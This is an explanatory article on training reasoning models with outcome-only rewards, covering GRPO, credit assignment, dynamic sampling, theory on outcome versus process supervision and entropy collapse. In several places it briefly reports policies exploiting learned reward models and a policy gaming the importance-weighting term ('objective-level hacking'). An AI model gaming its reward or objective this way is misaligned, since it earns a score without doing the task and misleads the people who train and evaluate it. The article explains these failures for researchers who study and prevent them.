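# Outcome-only rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning: instability, reward hacking and step-level signals

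## How a reasoning model is trained on final answers

Outcome-only reinforcement learning trains language models to solve problems by rewarding only correct final answers. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, has the model attempt each one several times, and adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Many of today's reasoning models were trained with some version of this procedure. It is attractive because nobody has to grade the reasoning, but its difficulties arise for the same reason. A single reward at the end of thousands of words gives little information about which words mattered, and a model can sometimes earn that reward with bad reasoning. Researchers have proposed rewarding the intermediate steps to address these difficulties, but step-level rewards have problems of their own.

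### Chains of thought, policies and rollouts

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A chain of thought is text in which the model works through a problem before stating an answer. In 2022 researchers found that models did much better on multi-step problems when prompted to write one. Sometimes the instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write long, useful chains of thought.

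In reinforcement learning, the policy is the model being trained, seen as a probability distribution over what it writes next. A rollout is one complete attempt at a problem, sampled from the policy, and consists of reasoning followed by an answer. The reward is a number assigned to the rollout. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a training loop in which the policy samples a rollout token by token, the whole rollout receives one reward, and an update makes successful rollouts more probable.

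In earlier training of chat models, the reward came from a second neural network that developers had fitted to human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces that network with a program, which might run unit tests on code or compare a number with an answer key. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) credits RLVR to Lambert and colleagues, who published it in an open training recipe called Tulu 3. For a mathematics problem, *SCOPE-RL* (2026) defines the whole reward as 1 if the answer extracted from the rollout equals the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The literature usually calls whatever makes this decision a "verifier", but many authors also use that word for a neural network that scores solutions, so "answer checker" is a clearer name.

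### How a reward changes the weights

The developer wants to raise the expected reward, meaning the average reward over rollouts that the policy would produce. Ordinary neural-network training would compute how the reward changes when each weight moves slightly. That is impossible here, since the checker only returns a 1 or a 0 for finished text. Policy-gradient methods get around the obstacle with an identity:

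∇J = E[ r · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

Here J is the expected reward, x the problem, y a rollout, r its reward and π(y | x) the probability that the policy generates y when given x. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make y more probable. The trainer samples rollouts, computes this direction for each, and moves the weights along it in proportion to the reward. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the direction is also a sum, with one contribution per token.

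With unadjusted rewards of 1 and 0, wrong rollouts would contribute nothing, and the method would amount to further training on the model's own correct solutions. This simpler procedure works to some extent, and *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares it with reinforcement learning under the name rejection fine-tuning. The estimate is also noisy, because it depends on which rollouts the trainer happened to draw. The standard fix is to subtract a baseline from the reward. A baseline that depends only on the problem leaves the estimate's average direction unchanged and can greatly reduce the noise. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a result that, under suitable conditions, the best baseline is the expected reward on that problem. The reward minus the baseline is called the advantage, and it measures how much better the rollout did than expected.

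Training then requires an estimate of the expected reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm for training on human preferences, estimates it with a second network, typically as large as the policy. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops this network and instead samples a group of rollouts on the same problem, using their average reward as the baseline. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), removing the second network roughly halves the memory and compute that training needs.

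### One training step in numbers

A small model might be given this problem: five crates hold 12 bottles each, eight bottles break, and the rest are divided equally among four shops. How many bottles does each shop get? The answer key lists 13.

The trainer puts the problem into a template that asks for reasoning first and a final answer in a marked place. It samples eight rollouts. The checker pulls out the eight answers and compares each with 13. Suppose two match. The rewards are then two 1s and six 0s, and GRPO turns each reward into an advantage:

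advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The positive and negative totals cancel, since 2 × 1.73 and 6 × 0.58 are both about 3.5.

The trainer now applies +1.73 to every token of the two correct rollouts and −0.58 to every token of the six wrong ones. In the notation of *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026), all positions in a response share one advantage, so the decisive subtraction and a filler phrase such as "let us see" get the same number. In the original version, the trainer also averages over the length of each rollout so that a long attempt does not outweigh a short one. The trainer then updates the weights. The probability that the policy continues "60 − 8 =" with 52 might rise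 from 0.40 to 0.41, while the other continuations together lose 0.01. The next step starts from the new weights with new problems.

The size of the push depends on how rare success was. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) gives a closed formula for the correct rollouts. If a fraction p of the group is correct, it reduces to √((1 − p)/p), and the wrong rollouts get −√(p/(1 − p)). For groups of eight:

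| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the formula divides zero by zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero, so the policy learns nothing from that problem on that step.

The advantage is relative to the group, so one wrong score affects the other rollouts too. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a training report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the example of a crash in the sandbox where a model runs its code. If the trainer records a reward of 0 for the crash, that rollout receives a negative advantage for something the policy did not do. The K2 team therefore discards the whole group. Keeping the other rollouts would bias the baseline, because crashes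 are more common in long rollouts with many tool calls.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) shows that with large groups the average GRPO update is the ordinary policy gradient divided by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's success rate on the problem. This multiplies the gradient by 2 at a success rate of 50% and by about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* cites a proof by Davis and Recht that GRPO in effect maximises an arcsine transformation of the success rate instead of the success rate itself. The two results agree, because the derivative of 2·arcsin(√p) is 1/√(p(1 − p)).

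Sampling rollouts is slow, so trainers often make several weight updates from one batch. In *Probing RLVR Training Instability through the Lens of Objective-Level Hacking* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the trainer samples 16 responses to each of 128 problems and then makes four updates. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at sampling time, and it clips that ratio. With a typical limit of 0.2, once a token in a good rollout has become 20% more probable than it was when sampled, raising its probability further on this batch no longer improves the objective. The same limit applies to decreases for tokens in bad rollouts. The original GRPO objective also penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

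### Outcome rewards and process rewards

One of the six wrong rollouts might look like this:

| Part of the solution | Process reward | Outcome reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1: 5 × 12 = 60 bottles | 1 | |
| Step 2: 60 − 8 = 48 bottles left | 0 | |
| Step 3: 48 ÷ 4 = 12 bottles per shop | 1 or about 0 | |
| Answer: 12 | | 0 |

An outcome reward is computed from the final result alone, while a process reward, or step-level reward, is given for an intermediate step. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an outcome scorer takes the problem and the complete solution and returns one number. A process scorer takes the problem, the steps so far and the current step, and returns a number for that step.

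Liu and colleagues point out that a step's label can stand for its local correctness or for its expected contribution to the final answer, and the definition leaves open which is meant. Step 3 does the division correctly but divides the wrong number. Its label would be 1 under the local reading but near 0 under the other, since the solution is by then unlikely to end at 13.

Under the outcome reward, GRPO lowers the probability of everything in this rollout, including the correct multiplication in step 1. A process reward would penalize step 2 specifically. The outcome reward needs only the number 13, while a process reward requires a score for every step, usually from a process reward model (PRM), a neural network trained to score the steps of a solution.

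### Why outcome rewards became the usual choice

Reasoning models are trained on final answers mainly because checking answers takes less work than labelling steps. An answer key needs one line per problem, while step labels require a judgement on each line of each attempt, and a single training update can involve hundreds or thousands of attempts. String comparisons and test runs are also fast enough to keep up with sampling. The other reason is that a policy trained against a neural scorer will drift towards whatever text the scorer overrates. A fixed rule that compares numbers has fewer such weak spots, and *Structure Over Scale* (2026) gives this as an advantage of RLVR over learned reward models.

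In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI released *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes training a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by GRPO directly from a base model, without first showing it worked solutions. The reward came from two equally weighted rules. One checked the answer by matching a boxed result or running code against test cases, and the other checked that the reasoning was inside the required tags. The reward therefore depended on format as well as the answer, but neither rule assessed the content of the reasoning. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, 512 in all, and training ran for 10,400 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and the chains of thought grew much longer.

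DeepSeek-AI avoided both outcome-based and process-based neural reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training and because retraining them takes compute. The finished DeepSeek-R1 did use preference models for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its second reinforcement-learning stage, since using them for longer risked the same exploitation. The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), attributes the success to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough compute rather than large-scale human annotation. The result is strong evidence that outcome rewards can be enough, but much weaker evidence that they beat step-level rewards, because the main run did not compare the two at the same scale.

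### Training practice in 2026

Training reports from 2026 keep the same loop but change parts of it. They cover open-weight models, so they are weak evidence about what closed laboratories do. *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) uses the same advantage formula as the worked example, with 8 to 128 rollouts per problem depending on the domain, and discards groups in which all rewards are equal. *GLM-5* (2026) uses the formula with groups of 32 for mathematics, science and code, but for longer tasks with tools it subtracts only the mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), on an Nvidia model, also leaves out the standard deviation. None of the three keeps the penalty for drifting from a reference model.

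The bigger change is that language models now do some of the checking. The search agent in *K2-Horizon* gets an outcome reward for a correct answer, but a language model decides whether the answer matches the reference. For office work, a language model inspects the finished files and gives a graded score instead of a 1 or a 0. *GLM-5* takes its binary rewards from "judge models or evaluation systems" chosen for each domain. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) treats rule-based checkers and test cases as sufficient for tasks that are easy to verify; for other tasks, the policy itself acts as the judge, guided by a written rubric. These are still mostly rewards for results. But a large part of the case for such rewards in January 2025 was that there was no learned judge to fool, and that is now true of only some of the training.

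Denser signals have also returned, this time from teacher models rather than process reward models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes an RLVR stage across many kinds of task, with 16 rollouts per problem, followed by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes a rollout and a specialised teacher model provides a signal at every token based on the probability it assigns to that token. *GLM-5* ends with a similar stage, and *DeepSeek-V4* uses one in place of its predecessor's mixed reinforcement-learning stage. The teachers in *DeepSeek-V4* are specialists that the company trained with GRPO, so their token-level signal depends on the whole-rollout rewards used in that earlier training.

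## Assigning credit when only the final answer is scored

Credit assignment means working out which steps of a rollout contributed to its success or failure. An outcome reward gives almost no information about this. Suppose a ten-step solution is correct until step 8, where the policy drops a minus sign. Steps 9 and 10 correctly use the wrong number, and the checker returns 0. If two of the eight rollouts in the group succeeded, as in the crate example, every token of this one gets an advantage of −0.58. The table compares that advantage with the policy's chance of reaching the right answer at each point, using invented but plausible percentages.

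| Part of the rollout | Chance of a correct answer, before and after | GRPO advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps 1–7, sound | 25% → 70% | −0.58 |
| Step 8, sign error | 70% → 5% | −0.58 |
| Steps 9–10, correct given step 8 | 5% → 0% | −0.58 |

The seven sound steps nearly tripled the chance of success, but the update makes all of them less likely. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) prove in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that this equal credit follows from rewarding only the end, because the reward still to come is the same at every position and the trainer always subtracts the same group average from it. PPO's second network can in principle estimate the chances in the middle column, while GRPO's group average estimates only the 25% at the start. *DRACO* (2026), on training agents for long tasks, keeps GRPO's reward and group comparison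 but replaces the single multiplier with a separate one for each step.

The reverse case is a correct answer with a bad step in it. Suppose the policy tries a substitution at step 4 that doesn't help, then starts again and finishes correctly. The abandoned attempt gets +1.73 like every other step, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat it. The same happens if step 4 contains a false statement that the rest of the solution never uses.

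### Why averaging works, and why it is slow

The update is nevertheless right on average. Suppose the policy starts a problem with a sound opening half the time and a careless one the other half. The sound opening leads to a correct answer 40% of the time and the careless one 10%, so the overall success rate, which serves as the baseline, is 25%. Most rollouts with the sound opening still fail, and each failure lowers the probability of that opening. But the average reward minus the baseline is 0.40 − 0.25 = +0.15 for the sound opening and 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 for the careless one, so the sound opening gains over many rollouts. In Mishra and colleagues' terms, the final reward is an unbiased but high-variance sample of the value of each step.

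Averaging corrects only errors that affect the answer. If the policy succeeds equally often with and without the abandoned substitution, the updates for and against it cancel on average, so the reward does not discourage it.

The averaging can also take many rollouts. With four rollouts of each opening per group, the careless opening succeeds more often than the sound one in about 6% of groups, and the two tie in another 20%. Roughly a quarter of groups therefore push the wrong way or not at all, even though the sound opening succeeds four times as often overall. Most steps make less difference than this. If a step raises the success rate from 24% to 26%, it takes about 3,750 rollouts with the step and as many without it for the difference to reach two standard errors.

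Credit is harder to assign in longer solutions because each step usually accounts for a smaller share of the result. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) models a rollout's advantage as a sum of hidden contributions, one per token. The update for each token then contains its own contribution, which is the signal, plus those of all the other tokens, which act as noise. If the contributions were independent and equally variable, the noise in a rollout of 1,000 tokens would have 999 times the variance of the signal. This figure is only an illustration, since real contributions are not independent or equally variable.

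Longer responses also make the gradient noisier. Its per-token terms mostly point in unrelated directions, so the variance of their sum grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens. Dividing by the length, as the original GRPO does, shrinks the signal along with the noise.

Some experiments suggest that giving every token equal credit can make training unstable. In agent tasks, a few actions decide the outcome, while most of the tokens are reasoning. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) describes GRPO runs with small models on the puzzles Sokoban and Sudoku and on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. With equal credit, the runs often reached a useful policy and then lost it. Weighting tokens differently either prevented this late drop or helped the policy recover, without any new information from the checker.

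### Groups in which every rollout gets the same score

Averaging needs some variation in the rewards. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group fail with probability 0.99^16, or about 85%. Such a group gives no gradient. A problem that the policy solves 99% of the time produces all-correct groups just as often. The chance that a group is silent in this sense depends on the success rate and the group size:

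| Success rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |

Groups whose answers all get the same reward provide no learning signal, but they do not bias the update. On hard problems, the rare groups that contain a success make up for them on average, though the resulting updates are infrequent and large. In a group of 16 with one success, the success gets an advantage of +3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. The missing signal matters more for hard problems than for easy ones because the policy has more to learn from the hard ones.

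Silent groups, in which every rollout gets the same reward, also make each update noisier because fewer problems contribute to it. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, reports that the share of problems with only correct rollouts kept rising during training. Mishra and colleagues also see a benefit, since GRPO concentrates on problems that the policy solves only some of the time. However, the policy can learn to solve harder problems this way only if it sometimes succeeds on them.

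### Repairs that keep the outcome reward

The best-known fix is dynamic sampling, one of four techniques in *DAPO*. The trainer discards every group that is all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling new problems until the batch is full. In the *DAPO* experiments, a batch held 512 problems with 16 rollouts each. Plain GRPO, starting from Qwen2.5-32B, reached 30% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Several other changes raised this to 42%, and dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. The team added dynamic sampling last, so the eight-point gain measures its effect on top of the other changes, not alone.

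Discarding silent groups doesn't change the average direction of the update, because those groups contributed zero. It helps by making the step larger and less noisy, much as if the batch were bigger, but it requires more sampling. *Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a model for Chinese school mathematics, reports generating up to 3 to 9 times more samples per batch. Saving surplus usable groups for the next batch recovered some of the waste. *DAPO* notes that the longest rollouts usually determine how long generation takes, so extra problems need not slow it much. Its run reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling.

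Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention as a Compass*, avoid repeated rounds of sampling by letting the batch size vary. Their trainer samples once, drops the rollouts with zero advantage, and adjusts the number of problems for the next step. They also found that when the policy solved a problem in every rollout of a first round, it did so again in the second about 70–80% of the time. A trainer can therefore skip many of these easy problems instead of sampling them again.

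*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked around step 75 and that runs without dynamic sampling did better after that. The paper explains that the filter can remove the correct responses to a problem and leave only inferior ones for comparison. This does not fit the rule in *DAPO*, which keeps or drops all of a problem's rollouts together, so the result may reflect a different implementation.

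Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that filtering treats correct and wrong rollouts unequally. For a problem with a 10% success rate and groups of eight rollouts, they show that filtering multiplies the average penalty on a wrong rollout by 1.92 but barely changes the average advantage of a correct one. They conclude that the policy learns to avoid its observed failures instead of building on its rare successes.

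The calculation is correct, but it does not establish the conclusion. Filtering removes zero advantages, which on hard problems belong almost entirely to wrong rollouts. The positive and negative advantages still cancel in every group that remains. The proposed remedy is better supported than its explanation. Gan and colleagues doubled the advantage of correct rollouts whenever less than half the group succeeded. For models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, this beat the best alternative by about five points on average across seven mathematics benchmarks. They compared the best checkpoint from each 200-step run.

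Dynamic sampling does little for the hardest problems because it mostly discards them. Larger groups help, but a problem with a 1% success rate needs about 300 rollouts for a 95% chance of at least one success. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) therefore proposes giving harder problems more rollouts instead of using a fixed group size. For ordinary problems, the benefit of adding rollouts may shrink quickly. Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics with groups of two, four and eight, and found that the gradient was concentrated in about two independent directions at every size. The model still learned faster with larger groups, apparently because they gave better estimates of those directions.

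A curriculum makes success more common by changing the problems. In *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Xi, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the policy most of a correct worked solution and ask for the rest. A policy that gets each step right 60% of the time completes a ten-step solution only 0.6% of the time, but it succeeds 60% of the time when the first nine steps are supplied. Any failure must then come from step 10, so the outcome reward acts almost like a step-level one. Training then moves the starting point back towards the beginning of the solution.

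With Llama2-7B, the method beat ordinary outcome-based training by an average of 4.1 points across eight reasoning tasks. Most of the gain came from mixing starting points, since moving the starting point back in strict stages was only slightly better than the baseline. The method also needs a worked solution for every problem, while training on an answer key needs only the final answers.

Easier problems can serve a similar purpose without worked solutions. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) analyses a one-layer model that must follow a path through a graph and gets a reward only for the correct endpoint. With enough short paths in the training data, the model provably learns to move one vertex at a time, and this procedure also works on longer paths. As the share of short paths goes to zero, learning becomes infeasible.

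### The Jia, Rakhlin and Xie theorem

Under certain conditions, the lack of step information that these repairs address is only a small handicap, as Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. They study offline reinforcement learning, in which the learner has a fixed set of n rollouts from an earlier policy and cannot collect more. The data include either the reward for every step (process supervision) or only the total (outcome supervision).

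The learner can try to reconstruct the missing rewards. It searches a class of candidate step-reward functions for the one whose totals best fit the recorded totals, by least squares. It then uses that function to fill in step rewards for a second half of the data, and runs any algorithm designed for process supervision. The theorem bounds the error this introduces. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every policy, the average total reward predicted by the fitted function differs from the true one by at most a constant times

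H^(3/2) · √( C · log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps and |R| is the number of candidate functions. C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a given action in a given situation to how often the earlier policy did. The number of rollouts needed for a given accuracy grows with C and with a fixed power of H. Methods that see every step reward also need a number of rollouts proportional to C in the worst case, so outcome supervision is harder by at most a polynomial factor in H.

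The result is surprising because a fitted function could overrate step 3 and underrate step 7 by the same amount and still match the totals. The proof relies on different rollouts passing through the same situation. If the errors before that situation varied a lot, some rollouts would have later errors that did not cancel the earlier ones, and the fit to the totals would be poor. A good fit therefore limits the error on each part of a rollout.

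The theorem assumes that the rollouts are independent samples from one policy, that the true reward function is among the candidates, and that the total is the sum of the step rewards. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, later determined more exactly how much extra data is needed when only totals are available. If each step can earn up to one point, getting within ε of the best policy from totals takes on the order of H⁴/ε² rollouts, while the known lower bound with step rewards is H³/ε². No algorithm can improve on the H⁴ scaling from totals, even on a simple chain with two actions per step.

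*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) derives a gap between outcome and process supervision for a different task, learning to verify chains of n reasoning steps. Process supervision needs fewer examples by a factor of about n/ln n, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. This gap is polynomial, so it is compatible with the theorem, but a factor of 20 would still matter greatly for a training budget.

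### Coverage, exploration and faulty checkers

The coverage condition is hard to meet for language models. Suppose the earlier policy made the right choice half the time at each of ten steps, and the new policy always makes it. If different histories lead back to the same situation, as when a robot reaches one spot by several routes, C is 2. For a language model that writes token by token, the situation is all the text so far, so two rollouts that have diverged never reach the same situation again. Jia and colleagues note that coverage must then be measured over whole rollouts. In the example, C rises to 2^10, or 1,024, and with 100 steps it would be about 10^30. Guarantees for process supervision depend on the same C, so a large C makes both guarantees too weak to tell us much about training on text and is not an argument for step rewards.

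The assumption that rewards add up also fits poorly when a solution succeeds only if every step is right. Ren and Xie prove that, for this objective, an offline learner may need about 2^H rollouts even when C is at most 2. In their hard case, only one sequence of H two-way choices earns the reward, so nearly every recorded rollout has a total reward of 0 and reveals almost nothing about which choices were wrong. With 20 steps, the learner would need about a million rollouts, but only a handful if each step were labeled.

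RLVR is online, since the policy generates its own rollouts. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) extend the positive result to exploration, under a related condition on how varied the reachable situations are. They also construct two-step problems where the equivalence fails. With a reward function of d parameters, a learner that sees step rewards needs about d²/ε² attempts, while one that sees only outcomes needs a number exponential in d. Their general algorithm requires an optimization that they describe as computationally inefficient, so it may be impractical even when it needs few samples.

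*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a setting closer to current practice, in which policy gradients train only the last layer of a simplified language model. If the starting model produces the correct response with probability α, the number of calls to the checker grows in proportion to 1/α. For a response of N tokens from a vocabulary of k, a model that guesses at random has α = 1/k^N. A process reward that confirms each token as it appears reduces the number of calls from about k^N to about N·k. For 20 two-way choices, that is 40 calls instead of about a million, ignoring factors common to both.

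Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu explain why this does not contradict Jia and colleagues. A learner may recover the reward function from a modest amount of data and still have to search for a response that scores well, in which case the barrier is computational rather than statistical. Their comparison favors process rewards because it assumes a perfect step checker and one correct response per problem, but its account of outcome-only rewards matches what happens with silent groups. They also estimated how often Qwen3-8B and its base model solve problems from a standard mathematics benchmark. Further training had raised the success rate across most of the difficulty range, but the estimate was zero for both models on the hardest fraction of problems.

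None of these results covers a flawed checker. The theorem assumes that the recorded total is the true reward. If the checker accepts some wrong solutions, the fitted step rewards will reproduce its mistakes, and the guarantee will apply to the policy's score with that checker, not to the correctness of the policy's mathematics.

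## How training on final answers becomes unstable

Noisy credit slows learning, but instability makes a model lose what it has already learned. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model solved 60.8% of a standard mathematics benchmark at step 3,600 of training and 0.2% at step 4,000. Over the same period, its responses grew until they hit the token limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. The model never recovered, because nearly every rollout now failed and so most groups gave no gradient.

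The training reward can hide such a failure. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Engineers therefore also track accuracy on held-out problems, response length, the gradient norm and entropy. The gradient norm indicates how much a batch would change the weights, so a spike means that one batch may undo a lot of earlier learning. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's next-token probabilities are. It is 0.69 when two tokens have a 50% chance each, 0.06 when one of them has 99%, and 0 when the choice is certain.

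Training can fail when the policy's entropy falls too low or rises too high. In entropy collapse, the policy becomes nearly deterministic early in training and stops trying new solutions. In an entropy explosion, the probabilities spread out until the policy produces gibberish. Verma saw both in one search agent project. Entropy collapsed at around step 30 in the first version and exploded in the next two.

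Restarting training after a collapse often doesn't help. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* that they went back to an earlier checkpoint, retuned the clipping and changed the training problems, without success. According to Dong and colleagues, in severe cases the model can lose general language ability as well as mathematical ability.

### Entropy collapse

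Suppose at some point in a solution the policy chooses substitution 90% of the time and induction 10%. The entropy of this choice is 0.33. The method a pretrained model uses most often is usually also the better one, so training tends to make it even more likely. If substitution rises to 95%, the entropy falls to 0.20. If training instead raised induction from 10% to 15%, the entropy would rise to 0.42.

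In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derive a general rule for how entropy changes during training. The change depends on the covariance between a token's probability and how much the update changes the token's score, an amount proportional to the token's advantage. Entropy falls when likely tokens get high advantages and rises when rare tokens do. The measured covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling.

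Relying on substitution reduces exploration. Once 99% of rollouts use it, about 85% of groups of 16 rollouts contain no attempt at induction. If the harder problems need induction, training will rarely produce evidence of that.

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve linking entropy H to performance R:

R = −a·e^H + b

The constants a and b depend on the run. Performance rises as entropy falls and stops at b − a when H = 0, so a team can estimate a run's ceiling from its early steps. The experiments covered eleven models from four families, trained with three algorithms, according to a June 2025 summary of the paper. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains.

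The curve describes runs without entropy control, where entropy and performance each move steadily in one direction, so a good fit is weak evidence that one limits the other. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared several entropy-control methods and found that their accuracy ranking did not match their entropy ranking. One method drove entropy close to zero early on and still reached 71.0% on the benchmark with a 7-billion-parameter model. Low entropy is therefore a warning sign, but maximizing entropy is not a sensible goal in itself.

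The clipping rule causes part of the collapse. With the usual limit of 0.2, a batch stops raising a token that starts at 1% once it reaches 1.2%. A token that starts at 90% would reach its limit only at 108%, so the limit never stops it. *DAPO* found that the tokens stopped by the upper limit had an average probability below 20%. It raised the upper limit to 0.28 but kept the lower one at 0.2, because loosening the lower one would let training push rare tokens to zero. If every batch raised a token to its limit, going from 1% to 10% would take 13 batches under the old limit and 10 under the new one. The change kept entropy higher and added two points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

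*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) switches off each clipping limit separately to isolate its effect. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower one reduced it. Training on real rewards also lowered entropy by itself, so clipping is only part of the cause. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces most of the entropy collapse to tokens with positive advantages and controls it by changing the weight of those tokens in the update.

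Cui and colleagues target the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of them out of the update, while KL-Cov penalizes changes to their probabilities. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's page in the documentation of an open-source training library, lists average scores over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
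| Looser upper clipping limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These gains don't guarantee stability. The run that fell from 60.8% to 0.2% was using Clip-Cov. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) found that, in prolonged training, a looser upper limit and an entropy bonus that switches on when entropy falls below a target both reduced collapse, though the target needed careful tuning.

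Responses can also grow too long because the original GRPO averages the loss over the length of each rollout, so a long stretch of repetition or gibberish gets only a small penalty per token. In the *DAPO* experiments, this let both length and entropy grow. Giving every token in the batch equal weight added only one point of accuracy but made length grow more steadily. By default, the trainer also penalized any rollout that hit the token limit, even if the reasoning was sound up to that point. Leaving those rollouts out of the update raised accuracy more, from 30% to 36%, and a penalty that grew gradually near the limit later added three points.

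### Training-inference discrepancy

The software can also destabilize training. Most systems generate rollouts with a fast inference engine and compute gradients with a separate training program. Both load the same weights, but they round numbers differently and do the arithmetic in a different order, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The gap is the training-inference discrepancy, and for a single token it is the ratio

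ρ = π_train / π_infer

If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 0.012 and the trainer computes 0.010, the ratio ρ is 0.010/0.012, or about 0.83. Ideally, ρ would be 1 for every token. Dong and colleagues measure the discrepancy at each step as the standard deviation of ρ over all tokens.

In some runs the rounding gap grows when it should stay about the same size, even though the system copies the trainer's weights to the inference engine at every step. Dong and colleagues studied this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, with responses of up to about 8,000 tokens. The model's layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

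Their explanation starts from the objective. The trainer assumes that its own probabilities produced the rollouts, when in fact the inference engine's did. Let X be a token's contribution to the GRPO objective, which includes its advantage. Averaging X over the engine's rollouts is approximately the same as averaging X/ρ over the trainer's. Since 1/ρ averages exactly 1 under the trainer's probabilities, the difference from the intended objective is a covariance:

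extra term ≈ Σ Cov( X, 1/ρ )

The policy can raise this term without solving any more problems, by making the engine's probabilities exceed the trainer's on tokens in successful rollouts and fall below them in failed ones. Dong and colleagues call this objective-level hacking. It differs from reward hacking, where the checker rewards the wrong thing, because the rewards may be entirely correct and the error is in how the trainer weights the tokens.

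The first test of the idea used truncated importance sampling, which multiplies each token's contribution by ρ. Without a cap, this would cancel the extra term, but a few tokens with a very large ρ could dominate the update, so the method caps ρ. Although the method corrects only the objective and leaves the two programs unchanged, the discrepancy grew much more slowly, entropy fell more slowly and validation accuracy improved. The discrepancy still grew somewhat, which suggests that it has other causes.

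Clipping was one of them. Dong and colleagues fixed the lower limit at 0.2 and set the upper limit to 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20. The discrepancy grew faster with tighter limits. By step 400, clipping affected only 0.13% of tokens in the loosest setting and 0.35% in the tightest, so a small number of tokens made a visible difference. A plausible reason is that the upper limit mostly clips rare tokens, as in the *DAPO* data, which would systematically bias the objective between rare and common tokens.

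### Sequence-level clipping and the test of causation

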